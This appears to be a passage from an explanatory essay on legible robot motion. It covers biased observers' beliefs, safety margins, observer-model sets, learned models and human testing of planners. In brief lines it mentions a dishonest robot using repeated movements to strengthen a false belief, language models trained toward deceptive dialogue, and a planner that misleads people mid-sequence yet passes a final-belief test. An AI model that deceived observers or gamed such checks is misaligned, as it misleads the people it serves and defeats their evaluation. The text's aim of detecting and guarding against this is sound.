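People see a movement unfold over time, and if they are biased, the order and grouping of the evidence can affect what they conclude. A sender never gains by splitting information into installments if the receiver is Bayesian. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the sender can gain in several standard situations if the receiver updates her belief only partway at each step, because repeating the information moves her belief further. By their account, Kobayashi has a related result that installments help the sender in at least one situation unless the receiver reaches the same belief however the evidence is grouped.

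An honest robot could also use repetition to strengthen a true belief. After one wide swing, a watcher who moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer gives cup B a probability of 0.31. If the robot reaches for A again and she treats the second reach as new evidence, she lowers that probability to 0.18, which is below what any single movement could produce. A dishonest robot could strengthen a false belief the same way.

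Choosing the right receiver is also a problem with language. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a "naïve" listener who assumes that what a speaker reveals about a feature is true, except for a small fixed chance of error. A suspicious listener could reach a different belief from the same words.

### Three ways to allow for error

The simplest protection is to aim below the limit by a safety margin. In De Clippel and Zhang's version, the sender prepares for the worst belief within a fixed distance of the Bayesian one. For the robot, a distance of 0.10 would mean keeping B at 0.15 or less under its own model. This margin covers any small error, including unforeseen ones.

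A margin makes the path longer or the guarantee later. To protect watchers with a b as low as 0.4, the planner has to aim for 0.06, which requires the detour for B to exceed that for A by 0.55 m instead of 0.22 m. On a straight reach to A, the hand gets to that difference after 0.81 m of the 1 m distance, compared with 0.45 m without the margin. No margin is large enough for a watcher with a β of 1, who gives B a probability of 0.31 even at the largest possible difference, 0.8 m. A margin also offers little protection against large errors, such as the 0.61 error of the watcher who misjudges the routes.

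A planner can instead use a set of observer models and satisfy the limit under each one. One model might represent a watcher who expects cup B, another a watcher who sees the table from the side, and a third a watcher who under-reacts. This handles large errors as long as someone has thought of them. The set has to include combinations of errors, because a path that is safe for a watcher with a misleading prior and for one who under-reacts may fail for a watcher with both errors.

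De Clippel and Zhang also consider a sender who attaches probabilities to several updating rules and plans for the average. That suits a seller, who can make up for a lost sale elsewhere, but a plan that does well on average can still badly mislead one type of watcher. An honest planner should therefore check its plan against each model of the watcher separately. This takes more computation, and the path must suit the most demanding watcher, which may be impossible. Pan and colleagues find the same problem with messages: if the range of possible biases is wide, there may be no message that leads everyone in it to a particular action.

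They narrow the range by learning about the receiver. The sender starts cautiously, with evidence strong enough for the most stubborn receiver, and weakens it in small steps until she stops responding. Starting with strong evidence makes sense because too much strength leaves him only slightly worse off, whereas she won't respond at all if the evidence is too weak. A robot that works with the same person every day could similarly start with wide swings and narrow them gradually. But each time it narrowed them too far, it would mislead a real person, and it would have to notice this from her actions.

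#### Learning the observer model from data

The third option is to learn the model from people's answers. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) trains a neural network to score how strongly each position along a path suggests a given goal. The method then adds up the scores for each goal and converts the totals to probabilities to predict the observer's belief. The network scores one goal at a time, using positions measured relative to that goal, so it can handle scenes with new arrangements or numbers of goals.

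The network was trained on 100,000 simulated paths of a robot arm to imitate four hand-made legibility scores, and its accuracy was between about 88 and 100 percent when the goals were in new positions. Because the labels came from those scores and not from people, the experiment shows that the network could represent the existing observer models, including any errors in them. Its accuracy also doesn't show whether its probabilities are the right size for a planner to use with a level limit.

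The network needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80 percent accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label by hand, though a rival method needed ten times as many. They add that a neural network is hard to explain and makes it hard to prove that a robot is safe. The training paths also ran through randomly chosen points, so a planner's search could turn up unusual paths on which the network is wrong.

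As a compromise, Wallkötter and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit formula and learning only some of its parameters. For the two-cup robot, these could be the prior and the product of b and β. This takes far less data and lets engineers inspect the model, but no choice of parameters will add a missing goal or an obstacle that the watcher can't see. A small set of such fitted models, with a modest margin, looks like the most practical choice at present.

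### Checking the planner on people

Whichever model the engineer chooses, the planner should select its paths before the test begins. Hand-designed or random paths would miss the errors that the planner's search exploits. New people should judge the paths, since the model may already be fitted to the earlier group's answers.

Each video or live reach should stop at several points. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a planner whose objective concerns only the last belief in a sequence. Such a planner could mislead people along the way and still pass a test at the end. At each stop, participants divide 100 points among cup A, cup B and "something else", and say what the something else might be. Seeing that option could make people suspicious, so a separate group should describe the robot's goal in their own words before seeing any options.

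The engineer then calculates the average and counts how many people exceed the limit. If 29 randomly chosen people watch a path up to a certain point and none exceeds the limit, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten similar people would. Lowering that bound to one in twenty takes 59 people. If each person watches all five paths, stopping once on each at one of four points, the smaller test needs 116 participants, 29 for each stopping point. Individual answers are noisy, so it helps to show some paths twice to measure how much a person's answers vary when nothing has changed.

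If people do exceed the limit, the engineer can look for the reason by asking participants which cup they expect before the robot moves, which route they would expect it to take to each cup, and what they think it can see. Their answers show whether to correct the prior, the route costs or the robot's presumed knowledge. If none of these explains the gap, the remaining possible cause is the updating itself.

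After any correction to the model, the planner has to search again, and it will probably choose different paths that the earlier results don't cover. In the example with two offsetting errors, the model was exactly right about the wide swing but wrong about the shorter path the planner chose next. The engineer therefore has to repeat the test with new people until the paths chosen under the latest model pass.

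The observer model can also become outdated even if the planner doesn't change. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* notes that its observer model is static, while real observers revise their predictions as they see more of an agent's behavior. Someone who has watched a robot swing wide every day for a month may come to read a straight reach as a sign that its goal is the other cup. The test should include people who are used to the robot as well as newcomers.
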